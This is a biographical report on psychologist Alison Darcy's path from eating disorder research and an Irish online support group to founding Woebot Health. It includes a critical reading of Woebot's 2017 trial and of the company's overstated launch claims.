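# Alison Darcy: from eating disorder research to founding Woebot Health

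## Psychology, software and an online support group in Ireland, to 2007

Alison Darcy is an Irish research psychologist who in 2017 founded Woebot Labs, later Woebot Health. Its chatbot, Woebot, taught people techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and ran until June 2025. Darcy first tried to widen access to mental health care through the early web, by building an online support group for people with eating disorders, and some fifteen years later through AI. Most accounts of the early years rely on interviews she gave long after the events.

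### CBT and the problem of access

CBT is a structured talking treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. It deals mainly with a person's present life, such as a row at work last week, and much less with childhood. Its premise is that distress depends heavily on how people interpret what happens to them. Brodwin (2017), in *This Stanford research is pioneering a new way of treating depression*, gives the example of someone who thinks "No one ever remembers me" after a friend forgets their birthday. This is all-or-nothing thinking, a distortion that turns one lapse into a rule about everybody. The person learns to spot the distortion and check it against the facts, which are that one friend forgot and other people do remember.

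CBT suits remote delivery better than many other therapies because it consists largely of skills that a person can learn and practise. Brodwin cites a review in *World Psychiatry* that found CBT worked as well online as in person.

That matters for Darcy's main theme, access. In *Making mental health radically accessible*, an interview with AI Fund, one of Woebot's investors, she said that therapy has many design problems and that access is the fundamental one, because most people who need help never see a clinician. She had made much the same point to Keane in 2019, in *Why Woebot wants to create a better mental health app*, arguing that the usual advice to "talk to someone" assumes there is someone to talk to.

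The claim that "most people" go without treatment is fair for the United States, though not by a wide margin. According to KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, nearly one in five US adults struggles with a mental health condition, and 43% of them receive treatment. About 55% of US counties have no practising psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker.

Darcy's second complaint is about timing. Even a patient with an excellent therapist spends nearly all of the week without them. In a 2020 interview, she gave the example of somebody in despair at 2 a.m. Five years later, on stage in Vancouver, she used the example of a 2 a.m. panic attack, according to Good Good Good's *Woebot makes the case for AI therapy in new TED Talk* (2025). More clinics would help with the shortage of clinicians but do little for someone awake at that hour.

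### From a psychology degree to a London bank

Darcy earned a BA in psychology at University College Dublin (UCD) in 1999. In a 2020 interview with Silicon Republic, *Humour is the best medicine for Woebot's mental health chatbot*, she recalled that she had meant to continue in clinical neuroscience and had applied for a programme in the UK, but decided to work for a few years first. She taught herself to code and got a job as a software developer at an investment bank in London.

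Darcy said she "wasn't a great coder, at all", but she enjoyed the work and saw the dot-com boom from the inside. People around her talked constantly about how the internet would transform every industry. In 2020 she compared this to how people were talking about AI at the time.

Then the market crashed. A much larger bank bought Darcy's employer, and all of her team's projects were scrapped. She still had a job but little to do, so she began looking for another way to use her psychology degree and the programming she knew.

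### The Bodywhys support group

She found it through a friend whose mother was involved with Bodywhys, the Eating Disorders Association of Ireland. Parsons, Murphy and colleagues (2021), most of them Bodywhys staff, date the charity to 1995 in *Review of Ireland's First Year of the COVID-19 Pandemic Impact on People*. That year, a group of parents of children with eating disorders formed a support group, as Ireland had no support services specifically for eating disorders. Silicon Republic's description of the charity as newly founded when she found it is therefore slightly inaccurate.

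The charity began with in-person meetings and added a telephone helpline in 1997, when it supported 226 people, according to Bodywhys (2025). It then tried to expand beyond Dublin. The timeline in Bodywhys' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists support groups starting in Limerick, Galway and Mayo in 1998 and 1999, and in Louth soon after.

These regional groups had the problem that the friend's mother described to Darcy. Rural areas had too few people to keep a group going, and anyone who walked into the community centre at seven in the evening risked telling "the whole village" about their eating disorder, as Darcy put it. Parsons and colleagues report that the regional groups had all closed before the pandemic, which fits her account, though they attribute the closures to "a variety of factors" and do not single out privacy.

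Darcy and the friend's mother started to discuss what a support group might look like online, and Darcy started building one with another developer. She has said that the useful part was having to step back and ask what makes something a support group, which of its features help people, and whether those features could work without meeting in person. They could not reproduce faces, voices or the circle of chairs with the web technology of the time, so they had to decide what mattered.

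The service, BodywhysConnect, launched sometime between 2000 and 2002. At the charity's thirtieth anniversary in November 2025, where Darcy spoke, Bodywhys said the groups still run in much the same way, so recent descriptions are a reasonable guide to the original. Members communicate by typed chat, without video or sound. Two trained facilitators attend each group to keep it safe and supportive. The groups are free, and nobody needs a diagnosis or referral to join. Parsons and colleagues stress that Bodywhys groups are not therapy, although people often leave them calmer and more able to cope.

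Darcy recalled that the online format let people "go a little bit deeper" and talk more about what was going on in their "heart and soul" and less about their immediate struggles. This is a founder's recollection from about twenty years later, not a measurement, though people may plausibly disclose more when nobody can see them. The observation stayed with Darcy, who said, "After that, I couldn't let go of the tech thing."

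The group has lasted. Attendance at the charity's online groups was 111% higher between March and December 2020 than in the same months of 2019, as the pandemic shut the face-to-face groups in Dublin. In 2025 attendance at BodywhysConnect and its counterpart for teenagers rose by 44%, and returning members outnumbered new ones. Meeting online can spare members the journey and the exposure, but the need for two facilitators makes it hard to offer a group at 2 a.m.

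### Was it the first?

Woebot Health's *Leadership Board* credits Darcy with "the first online support group for people with eating disorders". Bodywhys describes it slightly more loosely, as the first "of its kind". UCD's *Dr Alison Darcy* and a conference biography from Life Science Integrates, *Alison Darcy* (2021), both call it "one of the first".

The weaker claim is correct, because Andrew Winzelberg, a doctoral student at Stanford, had already studied an online eating disorders group in the 1990s. According to HealthyPlace's *Do Online Support Groups Help Eating Disorders?*, he and his colleagues analysed 300 messages from a group of about 70 people, mostly teenagers recovering from anorexia or bulimia, and found that 31% of the messages disclosed something about the writer's personal life and struggle with the illness. BodywhysConnect may still have been the first of some narrower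 type, such as a live chat group with trained facilitators run by a national charity, which is perhaps what Bodywhys means.

### Who used online groups, and did they help?

Darcy returned to UCD for graduate study and turned the support group into a research subject. Darcy and Dooley (2007), in *A clinical profile of participants in an online support group*, asked a basic question: how ill are the people who use these services? They recruited 138 users of an online support group for people with eating disorders and gave them questionnaires adapted for the internet. These were:

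- two subscales of the Eating Disorder Inventory-2, which covers attitudes and traits common in eating disorders
- the 26-item Eating Attitudes Test, a screening questionnaire
- the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale
- the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale

On every measure the participants scored significantly higher than the published norms for the general population. As a group they scored in line with samples of people whom clinicians had diagnosed with an eating disorder. Some of the subgroups, which were based on self-reported diagnosis, scored higher still. Darcy and Dooley concluded that online groups might be ideally placed to offer support and information to some people with eating disorders.

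These users were about as distressed as patients, which is evidence against the objection that online support attracts people with mild worries who could manage without it. But the participants were volunteers who reported their own diagnoses, and a profile of this kind cannot show whether the group made anyone better.

The wider evidence on that harder question is mixed. *A mixed studies systematic review on the health and wellbeing effects*, which covers online support groups for chronic conditions generally, includes several controlled comparisons of distress. One randomised controlled trial, which assigned people to groups by chance, found no difference between an unmoderated email group and an educational website. In another study, distress fell among members of a moderated live group, but the group did no better than usual treatment. A third study found no difference between a moderated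 live group and no treatment.

The same review partly answers the question Darcy and the other developer had asked about which features help. In one survey, people who read without posting were less anxious if they had found others like themselves. Among active members, emotional support and advice were associated with lower anxiety. Interviews also suggested that other people's "horror stories" could make readers more anxious. These findings are all correlational or self-reported, and few are specific to eating disorders.

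Members of an unsupervised eating disorder forum can also encourage one another to stay ill, which is the main reason for having facilitators. *Interpersonal interactions on online forums addressing eating concerns* (2010) starts from conflicting research. Some studies found that forums promote "pro-eating-disorder" lifestyles, and others found that they are an important source of support. *How a moderated online discussion forum facilitates support for young people* gives an example of such support. A fourteen-year-old who had suffered from anorexia since the age of eleven asked whether full recovery was possible, and another member, also in recovery, answered that it was, but that it would be long and hard.

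### Research degrees and a professional title

UCD lists three psychology degrees for Darcy: a BA (1999), an MLitt (2005) and a PhD (2007). The MLitt, or Master of Letters, was a research master's. Both graduate degrees required her to carry out and write up original research, but they do not alone show whether she trained to treat patients. Universities generally give professional training in clinical psychology its own degree title. Johnstone (2025), for example, submitted the thesis *Group Psychological Interventions for Individuals with Eating Disorders and their Carers* at Glasgow for a "Doctorate in Clinical Psychology". AI Fund describes Darcy's doctorate as a PhD in "Clinical Research Psychology", but this report follows UCD's description because UCD awarded the degree.

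This helps explain why Darcy is given two titles. UCD and Woebot Health both call her a "clinical research psychologist", which most naturally means a psychologist who does research on disorders and their treatment. Journalists and other writers often drop "research". Brodwin called her "a clinical psychologist at Stanford", and Harvard's D3 Institute, in *Woebot*, calls her a "veteran clinical psychologist". The shorter title suggests a professional qualification that the longer one does not. Woebot Health describes several of its advisers as licensed psychologists but does not describe Darcy as licensed, though her biography is only two sentences long and so is weak evidence of whether she is.

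Darcy has spoken of treating patients herself, including families she saw in her office, and UCD (2023) refers to her "clinical practice".

### The thesis and the gap after the ward

In her doctoral thesis, *An evaluation of a group cognitive behavioural therapeutic intervention for inpatient adults* (2007), Darcy studied group CBT for adults in hospital with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people restrict what they eat and can become dangerously underweight. She examined how the patients' symptoms changed and how they saw the treatment. Patients' views add to symptom scores, which can show improvement without showing what the patient found useful. She had wanted to know something similar about support groups a few years before.

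*Self-Esteem Group*, a later, unrelated study, gives an idea of what such a group can involve. It followed 119 women in an inpatient programme for anorexia who attended five or six weekly sessions of CBT aimed at self-esteem. Questionnaires before and after the sessions showed a statistically significant improvement.

While working on her PhD, Darcy noticed what she called "very little continuity" between leaving the ward and trying to use its lessons at home. In hospital, staff organise meals and are on hand when a patient struggles, but at home patients have to apply what they learned, often with nobody nearby who knows those lessons. Darcy thought it obvious that an online service could bridge the gap.

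UCD's 2023 awards profile traces Woebot directly to this observation, while in the AI Fund interview Darcy began from the wish to reach people before they became very ill. The accounts are compatible, but the first is about patients who have had treatment and lost it, and the second is about people who have never had any. In 2007 Darcy was still researching the first group, and she continued to work on eating disorders when she moved to Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher.

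## Eating disorder research and digital health at Stanford

Darcy went to Stanford University School of Medicine for a postdoctoral fellowship in psychiatry, after holding academic roles at UCD and the Dublin Institute of Technology. She probably arrived between 2007, when she finished her doctorate, and early 2009, since Keane wrote in May 2019 that she had moved more than ten years earlier.

### Positions and early research

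By 2023 Darcy was an adjunct faculty member in the Department of Psychiatry and Behavioral Sciences, according to UCD. Her main job was then elsewhere, as is generally the case for adjuncts.

Her position in the years between is less clear. A biography from the MIT Club of Northern California describes her as "Faculty" in the department "for a decade". She founded Woebot Labs only ten years after her doctorate, so the decade must include her postdoctoral fellowship, which universities do not normally count as a faculty post. She may have held a junior faculty position after the fellowship, but the biography gives no rank or dates.

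UCD and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences also credit Darcy with training "with the American Psychiatric Association", but neither explains what the training was. The association is a professional body for psychiatrists, so this was more likely a fellowship or a funded research scheme than a job. UCD lists "APA" among her research funders, along with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Davis Foundation. That would fit a fellowship or funded scheme, although "APA" could also mean the American Psychological Association.

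UCD credits Darcy with more than 40 publications, some of them about how eating disorders work rather than how to treat them. In 2013 Vandana Aspen, Darcy and the Stanford psychiatrist James Lock reviewed research on attention biases in women with eating disorders. An attention bias is an automatic tendency to focus on or avoid certain things, such as pictures of food or words about body shape. Patients may not notice it, so researchers cannot rely on asking them. In *A systematic and methodological review of attentional biases in eating disorders*, Ralph-Nearman, Achee and colleagues (2019) were still asking whether such biases are common to all eating disorders or differ from one to another.

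### Family-based treatment

According to Stanford Medicine, Lock directs the eating disorder programme in child psychiatry at Stanford, where he has taught since 1993. He and Daniel Le Grange wrote the treatment manual for family-based treatment, in which the parents of a young person with anorexia take charge of restoring their child's weight.

Eddy (2021) summarises the treatment's three phases. First, the parents take charge of meals and re-feed the child. Then the child goes back to eating independently, and finally the family turns to the ordinary issues of growing up. The reasoning is that anorexia sets back a young person's development and that the patient cannot control the symptoms, so the parents have to interrupt them.

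Earlier family therapists were more critical of parents. Lock and Le Grange (2026), in *Family-Based Treatment for Anorexia Nervosa*, describe the 1970s theory of "psychosomatic families", which linked anorexia to family traits such as overprotectiveness, rigidity and avoidance of conflict. A therapist using family-based treatment tells parents that nobody knows the cause of anorexia, a stance called agnosticism. The therapist also talks about the illness as separate from the child, which is called externalisation. Both are meant to reduce guilt, because parents who blame themselves may find it harder to insist that their child eats.

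Family-based treatment has the largest evidence base of any treatment for adolescents with anorexia. But only 35–52% of patients recover fully and remain well three to four years later, according to L'Insalata, Trainor and colleagues (2020) in *Confirming the Efficacy of an Adaptive Component to Family-Based Treatment*.

Few clinicians knew how to deliver family-based treatment. Darcy told Silicon Republic that patients could get the right treatment in only "a couple of places around the world", and that clinicians did not train in it because they might never see a patient with anorexia. Her first remark is probably an exaggeration, but the shortage was real. Anderson, Byrne and colleagues wrote in *Telemedicine of family-based treatment for adolescent anorexia nervosa* (2015) that the United States had a limited number of trained therapists, most of them in a few cities.

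Cost is another reason. Therapists usually learn a new treatment at a workshop and then practise it under an expert's supervision. Lock, Le Grange and colleagues (2026), in *Training Clinicians in Private Practice in Family-Based Treatment for Anorexia Nervosa*, point out that therapists in private practice, who treat many of these adolescents, have to pay for their own training and give up working time for it.

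### Training therapists online

Darcy thought this was "the perfect use case for the internet" and tested whether online courses could spread the expertise. *Optimizing Fidelity to Family-Based Treatment for Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa*, a Stanford study listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva and partly funded by the NIH, best matches her description. The researchers randomly assigned 47 licensed therapists to standard training or a new, more efficient version. The link to Darcy is circumstantial, based on the university, the treatment and the method.

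An undated recruitment page, *Free training in family based treatment for anorexia nervosa*, describes such a course. It may have been for the same study, though the entry requirements differ. Over eight weeks, clinicians would watch short videos, do exercises and take part in moderated discussion forums, then get supervision on two of their own cases. The organisers had fewer than 50 places, and almost five times that many people registered. The response suggests that plenty of clinicians did see patients with anorexia and wanted the training, so cost and distance seem to be bigger obstacles than the rarity of the illness.

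Keeping therapists in the training was harder. Lock and colleagues summarise a pilot, possibly the one with 47 therapists, that compared two versions of online training. Half of the participants had dropped out by the end of the course. Few used the case consultation that followed, and the researchers collected only 10% of the patient outcome data they wanted.

The larger trial that Lock and colleagues published in May 2026, without Darcy, went much better. They randomly assigned 123 therapists to weekly webinars or an interactive course, each lasting about 12 hours, and 95% finished the training. Afterwards the therapists could discuss a current patient with an expert in up to 12 one-hour group sessions. The two formats worked about equally well. The share of the therapists' patients who had gained at least 2.4 kg by the fourth session, an early sign of recovery, rose from 15% before training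 to 34% after it, which is close to the rate for expert therapists in trials.

That doubling may overstate the effect of the course. The first figure covers one patient from each of the 123 therapists. The second covers only patients of therapists who found an eligible patient and stayed with the consultation, which 47 completed. These therapists may have been the most motivated or experienced. The therapists also reported the weights themselves, and the trial had no untrained comparison group.

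Lectures are easy to repeat, but consultation remains the bottleneck because it takes up the time of the few available experts, just as the Bodywhys groups depended on trained facilitators. *Catch My Drift*, a commentary on the trial, therefore calls for forms of supervision that can reach more therapists.

### Treating families by video

The other approach was to reach the families directly. Darcy recalled that many doctors were "terrified" of doing anything over the internet because they thought they had to meet the patient or family in person first. She said it also took her a while to convince people at Stanford that technology "wasn't dangerous". They had some reason to be cautious, since adolescents with anorexia can become medically unstable and a therapist on a screen cannot examine them.

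Lock, Darcy, the psychologist Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a remote version in a small study published in 2017. They admitted only medically stable patients aged 11 to 18. The parents watched recorded training videos and then had 12 sessions with a therapist, by phone or online, over six months. Each session lasted 20 to 30 minutes, so a family needed only four to six hours of a therapist's time. In this format, called guided self-help, parents learn mostly from the videos and the therapist helps them apply what they learn.

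Nineteen families took part. On average, patients' body mass index rose from 85% of the median for their age and sex to 97% by the end of treatment. Symptoms such as preoccupation with food and weight also improved, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been anywhere from negligible to large.

The study is good evidence that some families can manage treatment this way, but only weak evidence of how well it works. It had no comparison group, so some of the patients might have gained weight anyway. Most of the families were white and had two parents at home, and all had been willing to try online treatment. About a fifth dropped out during treatment, and the researchers had follow-up data for only nine families. A Canadian expert panel noted in *The COVID-19 pandemic and eating disorders in children, adolescents, and emerging adults* that the weight gain was similar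 to that in clinician-led treatment, but rated the risk of bias as "very serious".

Darcy found "a greater intimacy" on video than in her office, because the laptop sat on the family's kitchen table. She could see where the parents were trying to feed their child, with the dog jumping up and other children running past. The study she was describing combined video calls with online learning materials and was one of her last before the company, so it was probably this one. The published results cover weight, symptoms and dropout, not closeness, so the intimacy is one therapist's observation, though a believable one for a treatment that consists largely of family meals.

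This advantage of working at a distance also differed from the one she had noticed at Bodywhys, where people seemed to open up when nobody could see them. Here, the therapist learned more by seeing into the home.

Anderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago also studied family-based treatment by video, from December 2013 to November 2015. Darcy told Silicon Republic in 2020 that the Stanford work had continued with government funding after she left. Grantome lists a federal grant application for training therapists online, and Doximity's *James Lock* lists a grant for online guided self-help that runs from 2022 to 2027.

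### Andrew Ng and the Health Innovation Lab

These projects put an existing treatment online. Darcy's next collaboration started further back, with the question of what people would actually want to use.

Andrew Ng was an associate professor of computer science at Stanford and one of the best-known researchers in AI. He co-founded Google Brain, Google's AI research team, and later led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu. More than 700 students took his machine learning course at Stanford in 2014, according to Stanford Magazine's *Machines Have a Lot to Learn* (2015). An online version in 2011 had drawn over 100,000 enrolments and helped lead to Coursera, the online education company he co-founded. Ng had already used the internet to bring scarce teaching to more people, and Darcy was trying to do something similar with scarce clinical expertise.

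In her interview with AI Fund, Darcy said that she and Ng started having "great conversations" about the overlap between health and AI. She had recently learned about human-centred design, in which designers begin with the people who will use a product and test early versions on them. She contrasted this with laboratory research, which began with theory and gave patients little say in the design of treatments. For her doctoral thesis, she had asked patients what they thought of their therapy, but only after it had been designed.

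Darcy led Ng's Health Innovation Lab in the computer science department, according to UCD. In a TED podcast interview with her, *AI therapy is here. What does it mean for you?* (2024), the host said that she and her colleagues at the lab tested many ways to make mental health care more accessible and engaging, including games, immersive video, face-to-face models and the chatbot prototypes that led to Woebot.

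The biographies do not date the lab or name its other members. It must have been running before Woebot launched in 2017, and therefore before the healthcare programme for which Ng's research group is better known. Stanford ML Group's *History of Our AI for Healthcare Research* dates that programme to a student bootcamp in September 2017. The lab was probably small and fairly informal.

### The case for machine learning in medicine

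Darcy set out her views on AI in *Machine Learning and the Profession of Medicine*, a two-page opinion article in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal. Darcy, Louie and Roberts (2016) argued that doctors have an opportunity and an obligation to oversee how technology enters patient care. They wrote that the medical profession was only just getting comfortable with electronic records while other industries had moved far ahead, and that doctors would have to catch up if they wanted a say.

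Darcy and colleagues attributed the progress elsewhere to huge amounts of data, more computing power and advances in machine learning. They described machine learning as algorithms that learn from raw data "without human instruction", and gave spam filters, personalised search engines and self-driving cars as examples. They expected the same methods to help tailor medical treatment to the individual.

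The phrase "without human instruction" goes too far. Spam filters, for example, commonly learn from messages that people have marked as spam, and engineers decide how to weigh letting spam through against blocking a real message. This helps the article's case, because doctors can oversee a medical system partly by making such choices.

One example was closer to Darcy's own field than a spam filter. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Machine Learning and the Profession of Medicine* (2016), the article cited Ellie, a virtual character that the institute had built to conduct clinical interviews, which are part of a psychologist's work. The article also included the question "Must a physician be human?", which Healthy Algorithms' *Article I’m interested in* (2016) quoted.

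### Leaving academia

Darcy started a company within about a year of the article. She told Silicon Republic that science is "incremental and sceptical by default, and it should be that way". But she wanted to make a big difference to a fast-growing problem, and the idea of Woebot was "just so out there for so many people". In 2019 she had similarly told Keane that she had to leave academia to build something "really dramatic and impactful".

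Part of Darcy's frustration was that treatments developed in the laboratory often fail to carry over into ordinary care, a problem researchers call the research–practice gap. She told TED that she had wondered why CBT stayed in clinics when schools could teach it before people became ill. A former Stanford colleague who followed her to Woebot Health told the company that a treatment in federally funded research takes an average of eight years to reach anyone who needs it. Darcy also remembered that Jim Mitchell, an eating disorders specialist, told her to "attack the big problems" because too many researchers worked on minor ones.

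Lock and colleagues began recruiting for their larger trial of online training in November 2020 and published it in 2026, nine years after Darcy founded Woebot Labs. They used the time to fix problems that had spoiled the pilot, such as dropout and missing patient data. Darcy accepted that science required that kind of patience, but she did not want to wait.

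## Creating Woebot: the 2017 trial, the company and Andrew Ng's role

Darcy and her colleagues at Ng's Health Innovation Lab wanted a form of therapy that people would use every day. They tried several formats before settling on a chatbot that used plain text conversation.

### From video games to a chatbot

The early prototypes included video games. In *This Robot Therapist Talks to Patients Via Facebook*, Bronner (2017) called the move from games to a chatbot "kind of a weird pivot". Darcy replied that with both games and chatbots, people know there is no real person to worry about, so they feel freer to explore and to say things that might otherwise be risky.

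The problem with games was that some people played every day, but others told the team they didn't like games, "end of story". The lab also tried immersive video, but Darcy didn't tell Bronner why they dropped it.

By Darcy's account, the chatbot immediately did better than the other prototypes, though she gave no figures for them. She told AI Fund that her "Eureka" moment came while she was watching a test group and saw a difference in how people engaged with it. The usage numbers surprised her too. She said the team had left out push notifications, assuming that people would find them annoying, but users complained that Woebot had not checked in on them.

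The winning design resembled ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a therapist by turning people's statements back on them. According to the host of the TED podcast, if someone typed that their boyfriend had made them come there, ELIZA replied "Your boyfriend made you come here", and when it had no suitable reply it typed "Tell me more". Weizenbaum meant to show how badly computers understand emotion, but people became absorbed in talking to it, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could be alone with it.

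Woebot resembles ELIZA mostly in form, since ELIZA did not include anything to teach users. More recent work at Stanford also influenced Darcy. It applied deep learning, a kind of machine learning, to conversational agents, which are programs that interact with people through dialogue. MIT Technology Review's *Andrew Ng Has a Chatbot That Can Help with Depression* reports that Darcy said this work made her think a bot could deliver therapy.

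Darcy came to see the absence of a human as an advantage. She told Bronner that one of the team's big realisations was that "some people don't want to talk to a human". Beyond her own prototypes, she had some evidence for this from an earlier experiment by another group, in which people disclosed more to a virtual therapist when they believed it was automated than when they believed a person was operating it.

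### How a conversation worked

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes an early version of Woebot. It opened each conversation by asking what was going on in the user's world and how they felt. Darcy told Keane that Woebot offered to take users through a CBT technique if their mood was low and introduced a new exercise if it was good or average.

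In Brodwin's example, a person whose friend forgot their birthday reports feeling sad and types "No one ever remembers me". Woebot offers sympathy and asks whether they want help. If they do, it suggests that this may be all-or-nothing thinking and prompts them to rewrite the thought to fit the facts. The next day they feel fine, so Woebot gives a short lesson, such as a video or a word game about spotting distortions.

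Conversations lasted from about 90 seconds to 10 minutes. Darcy told Bronner that a week of them added up to roughly one ordinary therapy session. That seems generous, because participants in the 2017 trial checked in about six times a week, which comes to an hour only if every conversation lasted the full 10 minutes.

Woebot also asked users to set a goal and followed up on it later. It messaged them every day or two to start a conversation, and each week it charted their moods and added a comment, for example that Tuesday had been their best day.

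On the first day, Woebot compared itself to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" and told users that a psychologist was monitoring the service, though not in real time. Woebot was not an emergency service, but it gave helpline numbers to users who mentioned suicide or self-harm. If a user's mood stayed low for a long time, it suggested looking for other help.

### Scripts, jokes and David Burns

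Woebot was a rules-based chatbot, meaning people wrote its replies in advance and programmed rules chose among them. It mainly followed a decision tree, a script that branches according to the user's answers. At certain points, language-processing software interpreted what the user had typed and picked the next branch. During the trial, the tree stayed the same for everyone, so Woebot did not learn from its users.

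Darcy described the method to Bronner as "a hodgepodge of different techniques" and said that the team could use a technique only where they knew it would have the desired effect. A script suits that aim because a clinician can read every line before a distressed person does. But users type things the writers didn't expect. Woebot's writers dealt with this partly by having it check its understanding. For example, when it couldn't tell whether someone was describing a relationship problem, it asked them. Darcy argued that a good listener would do that anyway.

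Chatbots based on large language models became a realistic alternative to scripted ones only after 2017. In 2024 Darcy told TED that Woebot's writers still wrote every line. Her company had just compared the scripted version with one based on a large language model, which composes new text for each reply. She said the newer version was about twice as accurate, but users didn't seem to notice a difference.

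The team gave Woebot a personality somewhere between Kermit the Frog and Spock from *Star Trek*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Depressed but can’t see a therapist?* (2017). One of its jokes was that a single therapist can change a lightbulb, if the lightbulb wants to change. The jokes fit Darcy's wish to make the experience less intimidating. She thought the idea of therapy put some people off, and hoped they would use Woebot and "not even realize we're a mental health tool".

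The cartoonish character also made it hard to mistake Woebot for a person. In The Irish Times' *Woebot is there to listen and help users track their mood*, Darcy said this was deliberate. She and Athena Robinson, the company's chief clinical officer, wrote ten "core beliefs" for the chatbot. One was that it should ask people how they felt rather than infer their mood by scanning their text, even though software to do so existed. Darcy thought this openness created trust.

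Fitzpatrick and colleagues adapted Woebot's lessons from three self-help books. Two were by David Burns, a psychiatrist who did much to popularise CBT: *Feeling Good* (1980), which includes a well-known list of cognitive distortions, and *When Panic Attacks* (2006). The third was Jacob Towery's guide to depression for teenagers and young adults. Darcy's team changed how people received this established material. Unlike a book, Woebot would send a message within a day or two if someone stopped using it.

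### The 2017 trial

Kathleen Kara Fitzpatrick, who had worked with Darcy on the Stanford study of family treatment by video, supervised the first trial of Woebot, which was randomised and controlled. Between 31 January and 20 February 2017, the researchers recruited participants through social media advertisements aimed at students at a New York-area university who felt they had symptoms of depression or anxiety.

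Of the 204 registrants for the study, 115 replied to a confirmation email. The researchers rejected 45 of these as apparently automated sign-ups, with nearly identical addresses and replies. That left 70 people aged 18 to 28. A computer randomly assigned 34 to Woebot and 36 to *Depression in College Students*, a free e-book from the US National Institute of Mental Health. The trial was unblinded, so participants knew what they had been given.

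Two-thirds of the participants were women, and most were white. The researchers did not require a diagnosis, but nearly half of the participants scored in the moderately severe or severe range on the depression questionnaire, and three-quarters scored in the severe range on the anxiety questionnaire.

About two weeks later they filled in the questionnaires again, with these results:

| Measure | Woebot | E-book |
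|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 9% | 31% |
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27, lower is better) | 11.1 | 13.7 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21, lower is better) | 17.4 | 16.8 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The difference in depression was statistically significant (p = 0.017), with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.44. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Here the gap was about 2.5 points, and scores at the start had typically differed from the average by about six points. If scores are normally distributed and equally spread in both groups, an effect of 0.44 means that the average Woebot user did better than about 67% of the e-book group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

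That is a moderate benefit for two weeks with a standalone program, but the average Woebot user was still moderately depressed by the questionnaire's cut-offs. It was also a little odd that the Woebot group improved by far the most on the question about physical restlessness or slowness, while its scores for feeling down, sleep and energy barely changed.

Woebot had no advantage on anxiety, which fell by about the same amount in both groups among people who completed the study. The groups also did not differ significantly on a separate measure of positive and negative feelings.

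Participants checked in with Woebot an average of 12 times over the two weeks, nearly always on different days. When the researchers asked about the best part of using it, nine people mentioned the accountability of daily check-ins and seven mentioned Woebot's empathy or personality. One hoped to be "friends forever" with Woebot. The most common complaint, from ten people, was that Woebot got confused or failed to understand them. Four others got stuck in conversations that looped.

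### How much the trial can show

The trial is reasonable evidence that students will talk to a scripted chatbot most days for two weeks, and that their depression scores may fall a little faster than those of students given an e-book. It cannot show whether the benefit lasts, because the researchers did not follow up with anyone after the second questionnaire.

The trial also cannot show that the conversational format caused the benefit. The e-book explained depression but did not teach CBT, so the benefit could have come from Burns's exercises in any format. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended comparing Woebot with an interactive online CBT course. They could not check how much of the e-book people read, and most people do not return to an e-book daily. Students who hoped to try a chatbot may also have been disappointed to get an e-book. Since all the outcomes were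 self-reported, disappointment alone could account for some of the difference.

The uneven dropout makes this worse. The researchers estimated the missing scores statistically, which works well only if the people who left resembled those who stayed in the ways that matter. They found no significant differences between them at the start of the study, but with so few dropouts they could easily have missed one. The dropout figures are also inconsistent, since the percentages for the two trial groups imply that 14 people left, while the overall total implies 12.

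Darcy had a financial interest in the result, which the paper declares. She had founded the company that made Woebot, and the company funded the participants' payments, which Stanford distributed. Stanford's ethics board approved the study, and the university collected all the data except the usage figures, which came from the company. The researchers did not enter the trial in a public registry, so readers cannot check the published outcomes against a registered plan. They considered the trial exempt because the participants were not patients.

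Later research has mostly supported the main finding. In *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* (2026), Jackson, Yeates and colleagues, who declared no conflicts of interest, found that depression and anxiety fell among people with tinnitus who used Woebot for eight weeks, but not among those on a waiting list. In *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (2026), Hang, Wu and colleagues combined 15 trials of CBT chatbots, including three of Woebot, and found an effect size of 0.36 for depression and no clear effect on anxiety after adjusting for publication bias.

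### Founding Woebot Labs

Woebot Health gives 2017 as its founding year, and one business database dates its incorporation to July 2017. However, the trial paper, published on 6 June, lists Woebot Labs Inc. as an affiliation. It also gives the company's earlier name, the Life Ninja Project, and attributes the usage data to an organisation of that name. Darcy's venture therefore existed in some form by February, when the trial was running, although it may not yet have been a registered company. The July date may come from a later filing.

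Darcy had prepared for the move into business with Ignite, a programme at Stanford's business school that teaches scientists and engineers how to go "from lab to market". She told Bronner that she still had "a lot of imposter syndrome". The Los Angeles Times described her early team as psychologists, linguists and software engineers. By May 2019 it had grown to 20 people, according to Keane.

Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger on 6 June 2017, the day the trial was published. The team had built the prototype on Messenger because it was easy, and test users liked it. Darcy connected this with the therapeutic principle that you "meet people where they're at", since people were already talking to their friends on Messenger. The disadvantage was privacy. The company said it separated conversations from people's profiles, but users still had to accept Facebook's rules.

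Woebot Labs claimed much more in its launch announcement than the trial had shown. In the subtitle of *Woebot Launches As World's First Chatbot Clinically Proven to Improve Mental Health* (2017), the company said that Woebot reduced depression and anxiety "two times faster than traditional therapy". The trial had no therapy group, and Woebot did no better than an e-book at reducing anxiety. The company also described Woebot as "acting as a personal therapist", although the chatbot told users that it could not replace therapy.

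In August Darcy told the Los Angeles Times that she was not worried about regulators, partly because Woebot had not overpromised. Her own descriptions were usually more careful than the release. She said Woebot did not diagnose anyone or replace therapy, and she told AI Fund only that it had reduced depression compared with a control group. But the claim about anxiety spread to newspapers, including the Los Angeles Times and The Irish Times, and the company was still making it in 2018.

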